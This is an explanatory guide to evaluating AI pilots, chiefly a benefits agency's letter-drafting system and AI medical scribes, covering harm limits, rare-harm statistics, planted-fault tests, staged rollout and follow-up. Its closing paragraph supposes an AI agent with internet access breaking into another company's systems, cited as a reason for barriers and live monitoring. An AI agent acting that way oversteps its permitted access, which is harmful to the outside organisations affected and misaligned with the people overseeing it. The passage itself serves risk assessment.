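A harm limit is a level of harm at which the pilot stops or may not be extended, whatever its benefits. The agency might decide to suspend the pilot if any letter reveals a hidden address, and not to extend it if serious errors rise by more than half a percentage point. It should write down both limits before the pilot starts, because managers who have seen a large time saving will be tempted to choose a limit that the results meet.

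The agency also has to decide what to do when the results are unclear. With 51 offices per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 points either way. If the measured rise is 0.3 points, the true figure could plausibly be between a fall of 0.4 and a rise of 1.0. A lenient rule, which blocks expansion only if the trial shows that the rise exceeds the limit, would let this pilot expand. A strict rule would block it because the trial has not ruled out a rise above the limit.

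The strict rule is fairer to claimants, who would otherwise bear the risk of a trial that was too small. But it can block good tools. With 51 offices per arm, an AI system that had no effect on errors would still fail about two times in three. Such a system would need about 180 offices per arm to have an 80% chance of passing. The agency could reach that number by expanding in stages and applying the strict rule only before the full rollout.

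### Harms too rare for the trial to find

Suppose the harm is a letter that reveals a claimant's new home to a violent ex-partner. The 3/n limit for injuries from AI scribes, which statisticians call the rule of three, applies here too. It is roughly the disclosure rate p at which n letters would have a 5% chance of containing no disclosures, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A pilot with no disclosures in 1,000 letters is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 disclosures in a million letters. The main trial would have 20,400 AI-drafted letters, and even if none of them contained a disclosure, there could still be almost 150 disclosures a year after a full rollout.

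*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives guidance on medical evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that there was none. The agency's search could miss disclosures because many claimants would never find out why their ex-partner turned up. If the search would catch only half of all disclosures, the upper limit doubles.

The rule is also of little use for harms that happen even without the AI system. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 patients were expected to have liver problems even without the drug, so the study included a comparison group. The agency should likewise search letters that caseworkers wrote without the AI system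 for disclosures, since caseworkers make them too.

### What can replace a larger sample

**Deliberate fault tests.** The agency can put known errors into drafts and count how many its staff catch. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The experiment is too small to give a precise rate, but it is a good reason not to rely on users' opinions about safety.

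People may check less carefully after a run of good drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The agency should therefore test caseworkers after they have used the system for some weeks, and the test should include few enough errors that caseworkers don't start to expect them.

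Fault tests can measure rare harms that a trial would miss. Suppose the agency runs 100,000 old cases through the AI system and finds that 50 drafts reveal a hidden address, or one in 2,000. It then plants 200 such drafts among caseworkers' normal work, and the caseworkers miss 40, or one in five. Multiplying the two rates gives one disclosure in 10,000 letters, or about 100 a year, with a margin of roughly 40 either way. The test harms no claimants as long as the agency removes the planted drafts before anyone posts them. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which may not be true. The agency could also use the same search to screen live letters, which may prevent some disclosures.

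**Incident reports** can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. The agency could print a phone number on every letter and invite claimants, charities and the printing contractor to report mistakes. It should not use the number of reports to estimate how often mistakes happen, because it does not know what share of people report them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' guidance on drug safety gives the same warning.

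Staged expansion limits how many people a hidden fault can harm. If 1,000 letters produce no disclosures, the rate is probably below 0.3%, so the next 10,000 letters should produce fewer than about 30. If those produce no disclosures either, the next 100,000 should again produce fewer than about 30. Going straight from 1,000 letters to a million could expose up to 3,000 people. Staged expansion works only if the agency detects harm quickly and the AI system stays the same. After a major update, the count should start again.

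### When a net sum and a harm limit disagree

Suppose the agency has tested two AI systems and scales the results up to a million letters a year. An hour of staff time is worth £24, and a faulty letter costs a claimant £120 on average in lost time and late payments.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved per letter | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Value of staff time | £4,000,000 | £400,000 |
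| Extra faulty letters | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss to claimants | £1,200,000 | £480,000 |
| Net sum | +£2,800,000 | −£80,000 |
| Harm limit of 5,000 extra faulty letters | Fails | Passes |

An agency that follows the net sum would adopt A and reject B, while one that looks only at the harm limit would do the opposite. Adopting B would be a mistake because it does more harm than good, so an agency needs the net sum as well as the limit.

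System A is the harder case. The argument for adopting it is that £2.8 million could pay for many things claimants need, and that a limit of 5,000 extra faulty letters is arbitrary, since 5,001 would be barely worse than 4,999. The argument against is that the agency gets the savings while the losses fall on 10,000 people who have no other agency to turn to, and nothing obliges the agency to spend the money on them.

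The limit's most useful effect is to change what the agency does next. Suppose a second check takes three minutes per letter, costs £1.2 million a year and removes 60% of the extra errors. System A would then cause 4,000 extra faulty letters and have a net value of £2.32 million. An agency that maximised net value would not pay for the check, because it lowers the total by £480,000. An agency with a harm limit would have to pay for the check or a similar measure, and would still have a large net benefit.

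A strict limit is harder to justify when the same people get the benefits and the harms. If AI drafts let every claimant hear a week sooner, many might accept a slightly higher risk of an error they could easily correct. The agency could ask them and set a looser limit for such errors. It should not loosen the limit on disclosing hidden addresses, because a faster letter for most people doesn't help the person whose address leaks.

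### After the pilot ends

The agency should record which letters the AI system drafted and check what happened to those claims six and twelve months later. By then, appeals will have finished, and some claimants who missed a deadline will have fallen into debt.

Follow-up is much easier if some offices still lack the system, but there will be pressure to give it to everyone once the pilot looks successful. COVID-19 vaccine trials had the same difficulty. Halloran recounts broad agreement to offer the vaccine to volunteers who had received a placebo, which made it harder to learn how long protection lasted. The agency has less reason to hurry, since nobody's life depends on faster letters. It could introduce the system to the remaining offices in random order over a year and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. Evaluators call this a stepped-wedge design.

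The published results should have a row for every party on the original list, including those for whom the agency found no effect or could not get data. A row that reads "landlords: not measured" is more useful than no row, because a landlords' association can then offer its own figures. Before it knows the results, the agency should also commit to publishing them. Otherwise, other agencies will hear mostly about the pilots that went well.

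### A wider set of measures for medical notes

Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, published a framework in October for evaluating AI scribes. Ekstrom, a doctor at Singapore General Hospital, examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use. By the framework's own table, five of them systematically measured both clinicians' time and their satisfaction. None systematically measured any of the four areas that Ekstrom wants to add:

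- how well clinicians and patients communicate
- whether notes preserve the patient's story, such as the order of symptoms and the family situation
- whether clinicians keep their own reasoning skills
- whether the scribe works equally well for different groups of patients

Most of these are third-party metrics. Patients bear the effects of poor communication and unequal accuracy, and the next doctor has to work from the note. Clinicians' reasoning is partly a user metric, though it also affects their patients.

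Ekstrom describes both a cheap and an ideal version of some of the measures. For communication, the cheap version adds one question to a survey the clinic already sends to patients and compares the answers from before and after the clinic starts using the scribe. The ideal version uses a full questionnaire after each visit, with a stepped-wedge or similar design. The benefits agency could copy the cheap version by adding a question about the letter's clarity to its claimant survey.

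For equality between groups, Ekstrom recommends that at least 30% of the sampled consultations be in languages other than English, where the local population allows it. Expert raters would look for errors without knowing how each note was written. They would compare AI notes with transcripts and with notes the same clinicians wrote before they had the scribe. Without the comparison with earlier notes, a hospital might reject a tool that is better than its current practice.

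No hospital has yet shown that using the proposed framework reduces harm. Ekstrom selected the six evaluations without a second reviewer and describes the risks as plausible rather than established. The framework also sets no limits on harm, so a hospital could measure all four areas, find that communication had worsened, and expand the pilot anyway.

### Cost, delay, privacy and gaming

Measuring third-party harm would take 6,800 hours and cost about £163,000 if the quality team spent ten minutes on each of 40,800 letters. That is roughly two weeks of the savings the agency expects from System A, and spreading the sample over more offices would halve the cost. Software could also compare amounts and deadlines with the case file for almost nothing, leaving people to judge the reasons. Cost is therefore a weak objection for a large agency, but a charity with three caseworkers could not afford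 any of this.

Delay is a stronger objection when a tool helps third parties. If AI drafts got decisions to claimants a week sooner, every month of extra testing would keep some of them waiting. But the agency can measure during a staged rollout and wait only where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse.

Counting third parties also means collecting data about them, which can harm them. To check whether errors fall more heavily on people with limited English, the agency has to know who has limited English. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues kept all individual claim records inside the state's secure system, restricted who could see them, and used AI models that could run there. This reduced the risk of a leak, but claimants still had no say in how researchers used their records. The benefits agency can also reduce the intrusion by asking charities for weekly totals instead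 of names, and by not publishing figures for groups so small that readers could identify someone.

Managers can also game a third-party metric. They might give the AI system only the simplest claims, which random allocation prevents, or reclassify serious errors as minor ones, which is much harder when raters don't know which letters are AI drafts. The agency should also define a serious error in advance and use more than one source of data. If the quality team reports fewer errors while charities report more visits, the agency should find out why.

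### Pilots too minor to need this

Many pilots need none of these statistics. If a team uses an AI system to summarise its own meetings and nobody else relies on the summaries, a user survey is enough, along with a sentence in the report explaining why the pilot is unlikely to affect anyone outside the team. Under the UK guidance, evaluation should similarly be proportionate to the risk and to what the organisation could learn.

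An organisation can decide how closely a pilot needs to track harm to third parties by asking four questions. Does the output reach anyone outside the team, or influence a decision about them? Does the system handle outsiders' private data? Can it act on outside systems? Would a mistake be hard to reverse? If every answer is no, the organisation can skip this tracking. If only the first answer is yes and mistakes are trivial, a monthly spot check and an easy way to complain are usually enough.

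Ekstrom argues that small medical practices should not have to produce statistical findings of their own, which is sensible because they see too few patients. But an allergy missing from a note can harm their patients just as badly as those of a larger practice. Ekstrom therefore suggests that clinicians write their own short version of about one note in twenty before they read the AI draft, and that small practices pool anonymised notes for trained raters to review.

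The number of users can also be a poor guide to a pilot's risk. If only three engineers test an AI agent with internet access, the agent might still break into another company's systems on its first day. The engineers need secure barriers and live monitoring, and a randomised trial would be no use to them.
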